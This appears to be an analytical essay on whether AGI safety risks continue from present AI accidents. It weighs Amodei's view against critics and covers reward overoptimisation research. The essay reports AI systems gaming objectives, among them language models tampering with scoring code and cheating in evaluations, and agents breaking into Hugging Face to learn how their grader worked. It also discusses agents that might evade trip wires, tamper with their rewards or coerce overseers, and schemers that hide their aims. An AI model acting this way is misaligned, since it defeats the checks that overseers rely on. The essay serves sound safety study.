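# Are AGI Safety Concerns Extreme Versions of Present AI Accidents, and How Should Effort Be Divided Between Them?

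## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of it concerns accidents, in which a system does damage that its builders did not intend. Researchers have long disagreed about how the accidents of present systems relate to the catastrophes that some of them expect from far more capable ones. According to the continuity claim, the catastrophes would be more extreme versions of the same failures, caused by the same faults of design and training in systems with much more power to do damage. Opponents of the claim argue that powerful systems will also fail in ways that have no small-scale version, and that studying today's accidents will not prepare anyone for those failures.

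*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda built around five design problems, describes a hypothetical office cleaning robot that illustrates the claim. The designers want a clean office, but they reward the robot for seeing no mess, so its score depends on what its camera picks up. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. The robot can raise it by cleaning, by covering the mess or by switching off its own vision. If covering the mess takes less work, training will favour doing that. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

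Suppose a far more capable system took the robot's place. Amodei and colleagues point out that some physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute every reward. A system that can act widely enough on the world could tamper with that device and give itself the maximum reward whatever state the office is in. If a person assigns the reward, the system has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. According to the continuity claim, such tampering or coercion is the same failure as the robot fooling its own camera, on a larger scale.

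The claim's best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the agenda's first author, who joined OpenAI that summer and now runs Anthropic. He defended it in two early interviews. In Conn's (2016) *Transcript*, he attributed the disasters that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes to the agenda's problems occurring in a system more powerful than people. A year later, in Wiblin's (2017) *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, he said that the same kind of thing could go wrong with a very advanced system as with a robot cleaning a house. He also allowed for exceptions, saying that some failures are almost certainly specific to powerful systems, but he doubted that anyone could identify them yet and wanted to begin with the ones people could identify.

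### Accident, AGI and misalignment

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design or training of an AI system. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, such as a criminal getting a model to write malicious code. It covers harm of any size, from a broken vase to a ruined power grid.

Some researchers dislike the word "accident". Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is "structural", like climate change, and comes from competition and bad incentives as much as from any one team's error. He also thought that "accident" makes an obvious and neglected danger sound unforeseeable. Several people who replied to Krueger understood the word differently. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, noted that people speak of the Boeing 737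 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes recalled that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger thought the problem was that "accident" sounds minor. These replies seem right about ordinary usage, where calling something an accident means that nobody wanted the harm but leaves open whether somebody should have prevented it. They do not address Krueger's point about incentives, because a developer who knows how to avoid an accident may still skip the necessary precautions if a rival is about to release first.

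AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. There is still no settled way to measure it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and definitions set different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores systems on ten cognitive abilities, each worth a tenth of the total. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for a system at the level of the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet the lower standard and fall well short of the higher one, so two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree about everything the system can do.

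AGI risk is the risk that very capable AI systems cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Part of that risk comes from misuse, but the continuity claim is about the part that would come from accidents.

In its broad sense, misalignment means that a system pursues aims or behaves in ways its designers did not intend. Shah and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a system that knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For instance, it might give a confident answer that survives human scrutiny even though it has the information that the answer is wrong. They call harm that a system causes unknowingly a mistake. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.

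Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from misalignment because they sort risks by remedy. They expect testing, staged deployment and other standard safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Against misalignment, they would treat the system as an untrusted insider and borrow from computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead groups reliability problems and loss of control together, under "risks from malfunctions". Someone who starts from the first grouping will tend to see two problems where a reader of the second sees one. Much of the argument over the continuity claim begins with that choice, although neither grouping is evidence about what causes what. The cleaning robot is also difficult to place in Shah and colleagues' scheme, since it is hard to say what a simple robot "knows" about the mess under the cover. They use the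 word very loosely, and count even an "instinctive" bias that a model has picked up in training.

### Three claims in one

People usually state the continuity claim as a single thesis. It contains three, and each can be true or false without the others:

1. The causes are the same: the faults behind present accidents would also be behind a catastrophe.
2. The remedies are the same: methods that prevent present accidents would still work on much stronger systems. Researchers call this transfer.
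3. Present accidents are the right place for research to start.

Even if present accidents and AGI risks have the same causes, they may need different remedies. An owner who suspects the cleaning robot of hiding a mess can lift the cover and look. Looking no longer helps if a system with the same fault in its reward controls the cameras, the reports and the door to the building. One of the remedies Amodei and colleagues propose, the trip wire, has this difficulty. Designers deliberately leave a weakness in the reward, monitor whether the agent exploits it, and shut the agent down if it does. Amodei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize the trip wire, avoid it and do harm somewhere less obvious.

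The same remedy can also work for present accidents and AGI risks that have different causes. Restricting what a system can access limits the damage from both mistakes and scheming, in which a system hides its real aims from its overseers to pursue them later. Shah and colleagues rely on this for their second line of defence, a set of access controls and monitors that should prevent severe harm even if training has produced a misaligned model.

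People who agree on the causes of accidents and their remedies can still disagree about where to start, which is a question of research strategy. Companies may fix present accidents anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who spent most of July 2017 asking researchers about AI risk, raised this possibility with Amodei. According to Kaufman's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei replied that safety research has short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so the field will tend to underinvest in it.

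Conversely, someone can doubt that causes or remedies carry over and still want to start with present systems, because ideas about them can be tested and found wrong. Amodei relied heavily on this argument when he spoke to Wiblin. He said that long chains of reasoning drift away from reality, and that the standard response is to find a related problem small enough to test now. He admitted that the small problem may not matter, or that its solution may not generalise. A new case of reward hacking in a stronger model is therefore evidence for the claim about causes, but it supports the other two claims much less than people tend to assume.

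Shah and colleagues make a separate assumption about AI progress, which they call "approximate continuity". They assume that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They put no limit on the pace in calendar time, since AI may speed up its own development. This assumption does not establish the continuity claim, which is about failures, because gradual progress could still lead to a sudden change in how systems fail, just as water that warms smoothly still boils at a particular temperature. But gradual progress does give researchers a series of intermediate systems on which to test whether old failures persist and whether new ones appear.

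### Kaufman's map of opinion

Kaufman began his project because he could not see why mainstream machine-learning researchers disagreed so much with people who put AI risk first. In the notes that open his *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), he listed five possible sources of the disagreement. A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), he had sorted opinion into three camps.

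He thought the largest group believed that nobody can usefully work on AGI safety yet, because AGI is too far off for anyone to know what it will be like. Most machine-learning researchers seemed to him to belong to this group. They could approve of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as good machine learning and still deny that it did anything about superintelligence.

Another view, common among people who were trying to build AGI, was that work on current systems would apply to AGI. They argued that either AGI would arrive soon and resemble those systems, or it would take longer and the lessons would still carry over.

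The remaining camp wanted a new foundational theory of what intelligence is, how a system should make decisions and how it should handle uncertainty about logical facts. They wanted this theory to be good enough to support a proof that an AGI is safe. Kaufman associated this view mainly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit.

He found three disagreements between these camps. The first was whether AGI will resemble current systems. The more it does, the more present work should transfer, and this question mostly divided people who thought it was too early to work on AGI safety from those who worked on current systems. The second was whether progress requires application. Machine-learning researchers doubted that anyone could develop a theory for years without testing it on real systems. The third was whether safety requires proof. People who wanted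 theoretical foundations would not trust a system just because it had been seen to behave well, so they had little hope for the *Concrete Problems* style of work.

The last disagreement matters most to the continuity claim. No number of successful experiments will convince someone who demands proof of transfer, because every experiment uses a system weaker than the one that worries them. Kaufman's conclusion that September, also titled *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), gives a summary of the argument for that position by Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project. Once an advanced system is capable enough, nobody may be able to correct it, and small design errors could then be catastrophic. People who do not understand how such a system ought to reason will make many errors. Advocates of this argument do not name a particular failure, and they count that as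 a strength, because deep understanding is meant to protect against failures nobody has thought of. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave Kaufman the usual reply, that deductions can agree with one another without ever being tested against the world, and that work is probably not progress if nobody can tell whether it is.

Kaufman was not convinced either way about whether AI risk should have high priority. He had heard some well-qualified people say the outcome was overwhelmingly likely to be bad, and others say it was overwhelmingly likely to be good. He agreed with the sceptics about pure theory but saw some value in safety work on current systems, mainly because he thought it would slowly build up a field of researchers.

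His list of positions has held up well, but it is weak evidence of how many people held each one. He thanks fifteen people by name and several more anonymously. Three of the fifteen had written *Concrete Problems* together, and he sorted the positions into camps little more than a week into the work.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Much of the literature describes the dispute as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, show that each label bundles several things together. They separate four dimensions, all of them matters of degree:

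- capabilities: whether the work concerns present systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether it concerns effects on society now or far in the future
- certainty: whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate
- extremity: whether it covers harms of every size or only the very large ones

Writers switch between these without noticing. For example, one guide that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote defines near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, but defines long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Writers then overlook topics such as lasting and irreversible inequality caused by algorithms already in use, which combines present capabilities with distant impacts.

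The confusion also makes arguments less productive. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to make progress. They suspect that much of the wider disagreement comes from a tension between how certain harms are and how extreme they are, because the largest harms tend to be the least understood.

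The labels also imply a judgement. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, observe that "near term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, while "long term" flatters those who use it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would drop the boundary and count all work to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, whether the harm is biased software or human extinction. That may be a sensible way to run a field, but it does not support the continuity claim, because two projects can both aim to reduce harm while the harms they address have no causes or remedies in common.

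A simpler problem with "long-term" is that it has become outdated. In 2017 Kaufman thought AGI was still pretty far off, both in years and in technical work. In April 2025 Shah and colleagues considered it plausible that powerful AI systems would exist by 2030. As of December 2026, the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Safety researcher Victoria Krakovna recounts that in July 2026 agents inside OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how the grader in their own evaluation worked. Testing a new model for interference with its own scoring is now near-term work, even though it involves capabilities that the term "long-term" was meant to cover.

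## Five design faults that appear in weak and powerful systems alike

The continuity claim, in its original form, rests on a list of five problems. Amodei and colleagues sort them by where the design process goes wrong. Sometimes the designers choose the wrong objective, the formula that scores the system's behaviour. Sometimes they can recognise good behaviour, but checking for it often enough is impractical. In other cases the objective is right, but problems arise during learning because the system has poor data or has to try things out. Olah (2016) announced the agenda on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

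### Wrong objectives

Side effects occur when an objective leaves out things the designers care about. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, a vase in its path has no effect on the reward, so the robot will knock it over if that is quicker. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they cannot add one for everything else in a large environment. Amodei and colleagues also expect unplanned changes to be harmful on average, because the current state of the world partly reflects what people want.

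One general remedy is to penalise all change. A crude version penalises the distance *d(s<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>0</sub>)* between the environment's current state and its initial state. A robot that keeps this distance small will also resist changes that people make. An office robot might put back a chair that someone has moved, while a far more powerful system would have a reason to stop people from changing anything.

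Designers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. They could also penalise influence, using a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's choice of actions can carry about the future. But empowerment ignores the size of an effect. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as one bit, because the agent can only press it or not.

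OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known real case of reward hacking. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would have raced well. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

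It is tempting to blame such cases on careless designers. Amodei and colleagues reply that wrong objectives have general causes, which careful designers face too:

- A system sees only part of its environment.
- Complicated software has bugs that a system can exploit.
- A reward that a neural network has learned may be far too high for some odd inputs.
- A proxy that normally tracks the goal may stop tracking it under pressure. A robot whose reward depends on how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain.
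- A reward can feed on itself, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular.

A decade later, OpenAI had a similar feedback loop. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), one of the company's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained on those scores mentioned creatures more often. OpenAI then trained new models on those models' answers, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

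Amodei and colleagues expect reward hacking to become more common as agents grow more complex, because a larger set of possible strategies is more likely to include a way to cheat. In the extreme case, a system tampers with its own reward or coerces the person who assigns it.

### Oversight that costs too much

A cleaning robot has to guess what to throw away from a few answers by its owner. Asking about every object would prevent mistakes, but nobody would buy a robot that did so. The agenda calls this problem scalable oversight. Some of the guesses are subtle. In the 2016 interview that Conn published, Amodei gave his interviewer, the risk researcher Seth Baum, the example of a concert ticket, which is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after. When the full check is impractical, designers train the robot on a simpler one, such as whether any dirt is visible, which gives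 it new opportunities for reward hacking.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes a medical case. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise cancer doctors. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so Watson's advice was based on treatment guidelines and journal articles. Then US regulators approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. The guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The project closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

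The agenda gives no catastrophe specific to this problem, but a system that works too fast for people to check, or on questions too hard for them, can win their approval by deceiving them. In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that his team's early work on learning a reward from human judgements had not solved the problem of AI systems tricking people.

### Trouble during learning

A system that learns by trial and error has to take some actions whose results it cannot predict. The cleaning robot might try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, and a helicopter learning to fly might crash into the ground. Engineers can prevent the crash with a fixed rule that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. The rule works because only a few things can go wrong and the designers know what they are. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such rules for every possible failure of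 an agent that runs a power grid.

This problem is called safe exploration, and one proposed remedy is to let the system experiment only where people can undo its mistakes. A small drone can practise high above the ground, where there is time to rescue it. Amodei described a larger case to Wiblin, in which an AGI is put in charge of the stock market or the whole economy before it has learned to run it well. The damage could take a long time to undo, and nobody knows what the equivalent of the drone's safe height would be. He put Bostrom's fear that an AGI could destroy humanity at the extreme end of the range.

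Amodei had seen distributional shift himself in speech recognition. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech understood Americans almost perfectly but did terribly with British or Indian accents. Such systems are also often confident when they are wrong. His best-known example dates from 2015, when Google's photo app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a software developer, and a friend as gorillas. Both are Black. Amodei attributed the error to training photographs in which most of the people were white. Two former Google employees gave much the same account in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), and added that the company had asked too few of its staff to test the feature before release.

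Large shifts between training and use are hard to correct for mathematically. Let *p<sub>0</sub>* be the distribution of situations in training and *p\** the distribution in use. Suppose an input *x* has the same relation to the correct answer *y* in both, so that *p<sub>0</sub>(y|x) = p\*(y|x)*. Engineers can then estimate how well the system will perform in its new setting by giving each training example the weight *p\*(x)/p<sub>0</sub>(x)*, but they cannot test that assumption. The variance of the estimate also becomes very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close. If a situation has no counterpart in training, *p<sub>0</sub>(x)* is zero and the weight is undefined. The method therefore fails for the most unfamiliar situations, which matter most for AGI risk.

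As an extreme case, Amodei suggested an AGI trained in a simulation and then released into the real world. When Wiblin remarked that this was just the same problem in an extreme form, Amodei went further and imagined a system building a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to capture its energy. No system would have built one before, so no training data would cover it.

### One thread from short term to long term

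Wiblin asked Amodei how the five problems connect present concerns with distant ones. Amodei answered that he and his co-authors had looked for problems with both a short-term and a long-term version. He disliked treating the two as separate topics that compete for effort, and wanted research to connect them. Researchers would identify a fundamental problem, work on it in the systems they had, and update their techniques as systems became more powerful. He compared this to reinforcement learning, which covers everything from an agent walking across a grid to one that plays Go, and might one day cover a system as intelligent as a person. He saw no reason why safety research should not cover the same range.

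This plan depended on testing at each step, and nobody could study AGI directly in 2017 because nobody could build one. In the earlier interview with Baum, which Conn published, he described the process as guessing that a system has a problem, testing it, finding that it has only part of the problem, and trying again. He called his disagreement with people who studied extreme scenarios tactical, and said he was glad someone was thinking about those scenarios.

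He also told Wiblin why he thought the same fault gets worse. Developers had been able to build self-driving cars that were 99.9% safe for years, he said, but they needed 99.999%. An AGI would act in a much broader domain and could quickly do a lot of harm if it failed. This is the most convincing version of the continuity claim because it doesn't require a new kind of failure. The danger can rise even as the error rate falls, as long as the harm from each error grows faster than errors become rarer.

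Some of Amodei's colleagues told him his work was ordinary machine learning and they could not see how it connected to AGI. He accepted that they might be right, since the eventual AGI systems could be too different for his work to matter. In that case, he would have spent his time on another useful direction in machine learning, and safety research would have had to wait anyway. If the work did carry over, the head start would be very valuable.

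The argument is good for someone whose only alternative is to wait. But someone who thinks theory, regulation or slower development could have helped in the meantime will count the lost effort against it. Amodei also thought his work might speed up AI progress a little, though he called that effect minor. Anyone who thinks the world needs more time will see that as a drawback, even if the work is "useful machine learning anyway".

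Amodei conceded that some problems are almost certainly specific to powerful systems, and said that work on them would have to wait until very late in the process unless somebody identified them sooner. That is reasonable if such problems appear while people can still correct the system, but it will be too late if they first appear after that. Amodei was fairly relaxed about this. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it approached, and he compared his research to installing a fire alarm.

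### A shared description may hide different mechanisms

The boat in the lagoon had the wrong objective, and so would an AGI that seized control of its reward. But this means little more than that the designers wanted one thing and trained for another. Two accidents can fit that description and have different causes, just as flu and malaria both cause fever but need different treatments. Showing that two accidents have the same cause requires comparing what happened inside the two systems and checking whether the same remedy would have prevented both.

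The boat's fault lies in its points for targets, which DeepMind (2020) treats as a shaping reward, a bonus given along the way to help an agent learn. Such bonuses can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that they depend only on the change in some measure of position, such as distance along the course. With a potential-based bonus, the boat would lose on the way back whatever it gained by moving forward, so circling in the lagoon would earn essentially nothing.

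*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes language models that exploited bugs in scoring code or tampered with the task to get impossibly high scores. Unlike the boat agent, which had no information about what its designers wanted beyond the score, these models could tell that users did not want this, and they disavowed such strategies when asked.

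The two faults need different fixes. An explanation of the race's real aim would have helped the boat agent if it had been able to use one. But MIRI reports a test in which reward hacking occurred 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended. The increase may be noise, but the request clearly did not solve the problem.

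Defenders of the continuity claim can still rightly reply that in both cases training favoured whatever raised a score, and the score differed from what people wanted. Reward hacking has also persisted even though people now build a completely different kind of system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. This is considerable evidence that the fault in training persists, but it does not show that the same remedies will work.

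OpenAI recognized this difficulty in 2016. One of its suggestions was to train an agent on many similar games until it learned a "common sense" reward, such as a preference for finishing races. But if driving off the road carried only a small penalty in all those games, the agent might generalize that small penalty to situations where the stakes are much higher. The remedy for reward hacking would then have led to a distributional shift problem.

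The five faults may also change in different ways as systems improve. According to Amodei and colleagues, a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, so greater capability will not remove this fault. Faults of learning would disappear if the system had perfect beliefs, so a more capable system should have fewer of them in any given situation. But people will also use more capable systems in less familiar situations. Nobody can tell from the list alone which effect will be larger.

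Google's experience with photographs suggests that fixing a fault in one product may do little to prevent it in others. After its photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the company stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. When The New York Times tried the app eight years later, it found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. Google Lens, a newer tool, matched a picture of a gorilla with pictures of other gorillas but did not name the animal, so the technology had probably improved and the company still did not trust it. Years after the original error, a Google home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and the company fixed the fault before release. Blocking the label in the app had not prevented the error in the camera. Testing before release was a more general safeguard, since it caught the camera's error and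 a lack of it had let the first one through.

### Accident or misuse

Krueger narrowed his complaint about the word "accident" as people replied to him. He added a note that he mainly objected to pairing it with "misuse", as if every catastrophe had to be one or the other. "Misuse" suggests that someone intended the catastrophe. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of doing so in return for a large personal benefit.

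Steven Byrnes gave the best defence of the word "accident". He argued that people need a way to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of those who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers assume he means the second, even after he has insisted many times that he means the first. Krueger, who gave detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems*, granted that the paper had probably made a useful simplification by drawing this line.

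Byrnes in turn agreed that the categories of accident and misuse leave things out. He gave the example of a war in which each side's AGI helps its generals to win, as they asked, and humanity dies in the crossfire. By his definitions this is not misuse, and it is not an accident either, because neither system did anything its designers never wanted. Both concessions seem right. "Accident" is an adequate name for unintended behaviour, but a poor one for every failure that isn't misuse.

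The agenda from Shah and colleagues includes Krueger's category as a separate class called structural risks, which are harms that arise between several agents when no single one is at fault. It lists incentives and culture among the causes. But it concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because each structural risk often needs its own remedy.

Another reason to keep misuse separate from unintended behaviour is that using one term for both would make it harder to notice that reducing one risk may increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably obeys its operator will also obey a malicious one. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle.

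### What investigators blamed

Raji and Dobbe, writing at the AI Now Institute, object to the agenda on different grounds. They matched real incidents to three of its five problems and argue that the important causes of those incidents mostly lay outside the software.

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads are exploring in the agenda's sense, and pedestrians and other drivers bear some of the risk. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did, and it blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

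A Tesla driver had died in Florida two years earlier, when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, a property researchers call safe interruptibility, but he did nothing. The board named overreliance on automation among the causes and criticised the way the car monitored his engagement through the steering wheel.

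Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize. This public contest to improve the company's film recommendations led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. They doubt that Netflix would have compromised so willingly without a legal duty. They argue that the agenda assumes well-meaning designers, whereas a company may knowingly accept harm to others.

The agenda's definition of an accident excludes harms that a company knowingly accepts, so the Netflix case does not count against the five faults. Amodei and colleagues list privacy separately, among related problems. Whether safety should be defined more broadly is a separate question, and someone may reasonably want a broader definition.

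The crashes are a more serious challenge, though the technical faults in them were real. Uber's car would probably not have hit the woman if its software had recognised her, and it might not have hit her if the operator had been watching the road instead of a phone. An investigator can fairly blame the company's culture while an engineer fixes the software. Amodei and colleagues never offered their methods as a substitute for extensive testing or careful design. Since Raji and Dobbe chose a handful of incidents to fit the agenda's categories, their paper cannot show how often institutions are the main cause.

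It does show that a safety measure can fail because nobody uses it, which a laboratory test would not reveal. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, responded to an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* using system safety, a branch of engineering that studies whole organisations as well as their machines. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw on older engineering disasters to argue that AI developers should be able to trace who is responsible for each requirement and should treat organisational problems as central to engineering.

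These institutional failures are compatible with the continuity claim and may even extend it. Uber could monitor its operators but seldom did, and a company could be just as careless about monitoring an AGI. The pressure to release first, which worries Krueger, also affects ordinary products. But a better reward function would not fix either problem, so research limited to the five design faults would miss both problems in weak and powerful systems alike.

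## How stronger optimisation enlarges a small error in the goal

Better learning leaves a wrong objective in place and can make the results worse, because a system that gets better at raising its score also gets better at finding cases where the score and the goal differ. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

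Optimisation here means any process that pushes a system towards a higher score. A developer can optimise by training a model, or by generating many answers and keeping the one that scores best. More training or more answers make the optimisation stronger.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple numerical example. A model can give three answers to a question. Two are common, with a 49% chance each, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a 2% chance and a true quality of 0.4, but it has a feature that the scoring system wrongly rewards. The scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so the worst answer has the highest score.

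Suppose a developer draws several answers and keeps the one that scores highest. The average quality of the kept answer is 0.74 with one draw and 0.84 with four or five, because the best answer is usually among them and the worst rarely is. With twenty draws, the average is slightly lower than with one. With a hundred, it falls to 0.47, because the worst answer turns up 87% of the time and gets the top score whenever it does. The scoring system does not change, but a developer who tried only five draws would have thought it worked well.

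### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for human judgement. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the proxy's errors would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They could then optimise answers against a small model and score them with the large one, treating its score as the "true" reward.

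They measured the strength of optimisation by how far the model's answers had moved from those of the starting model. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and *d* is its square root. When a developer keeps the best of *n* samples, the divergence is *log n − (n − 1)/n*. The true reward followed a simple formula:

*R = d(α − βd)*

Here *α* is the rate at which true reward rises at first, and *β* is the rate at which the proxy's error eats into the gain. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1, the error looks minor to begin with:

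| *d* | True reward | Share of the gain lost to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 30% |
| 5 | 2.5 (the peak) | 50% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 12 | −2.4 | 120% |

Beyond *d* = 10 the model is worse than it was before anyone optimised it, although *β* has not changed.

These coefficients are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after looking at runs with up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted results well for up to 60,000. But *d* is only about 3.2 at 60,000 samples, and reaching 5 this way would take roughly 200 billion. The negative part of the table is therefore an extrapolation, though true reward did rise and then fall in the experiments.

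Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, *R = d(α − β log d)*, which bends down more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also over-optimise, and that this second curve fits them too.

The curve describes the effect of optimisation, not capability, because *d* measures how strongly a developer has optimised a model against its proxy, and a capable model can be optimised lightly. When Gao and colleagues compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence in both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same. This is evidence against the view that a bigger model always exploits its reward more. However, it comes from only two model sizes, and Gao and colleagues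 warned that their laws might break down for models capable of actively manipulating the proxy.

Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, and more preference data also helped. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much data can help. They repeated the experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the humans. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the divergence *K* or the logarithm of the number of comparisons *M*, whichever is smaller. Once *K* passes *log M*, further optimisation brings no further gain and risks doing harm. Doubling the maximum gain requires quadrupling *log M*, which would mean going from a thousand comparisons to about a trillion. The best true rewards in their experiments fitted this pattern closely, although a plain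 logarithm fitted nearly as well in several cases. The researchers have not yet tested the pattern on human preferences.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgements as they go. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this *k* times raises the final reward by *βd log k*, so going from one round to ten helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

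True reward does not always fall as the proxy score rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. During training, the proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. The developers would have wasted their effort without making the model worse.

### Why the link breaks at the extremes

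Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that the law lumps together:

- **Regressional:** the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise.
- **Extremal:** the proxy tracked the goal in ordinary conditions, and optimisation pushes the system into conditions where it no longer does.
- **Causal:** someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, like a teacher who alters the marks.
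- **Adversarial:** another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Noise alone cannot explain a curve that turns down. If goal and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected value of the goal always rises with the proxy score, by a fixed fraction of the proxy's rise, *Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))*. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the extremal mechanism. In their example, a reward model is trained on answers in which the longer ones happened to be better, so it scores length highly. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, and the extra length no longer helps.

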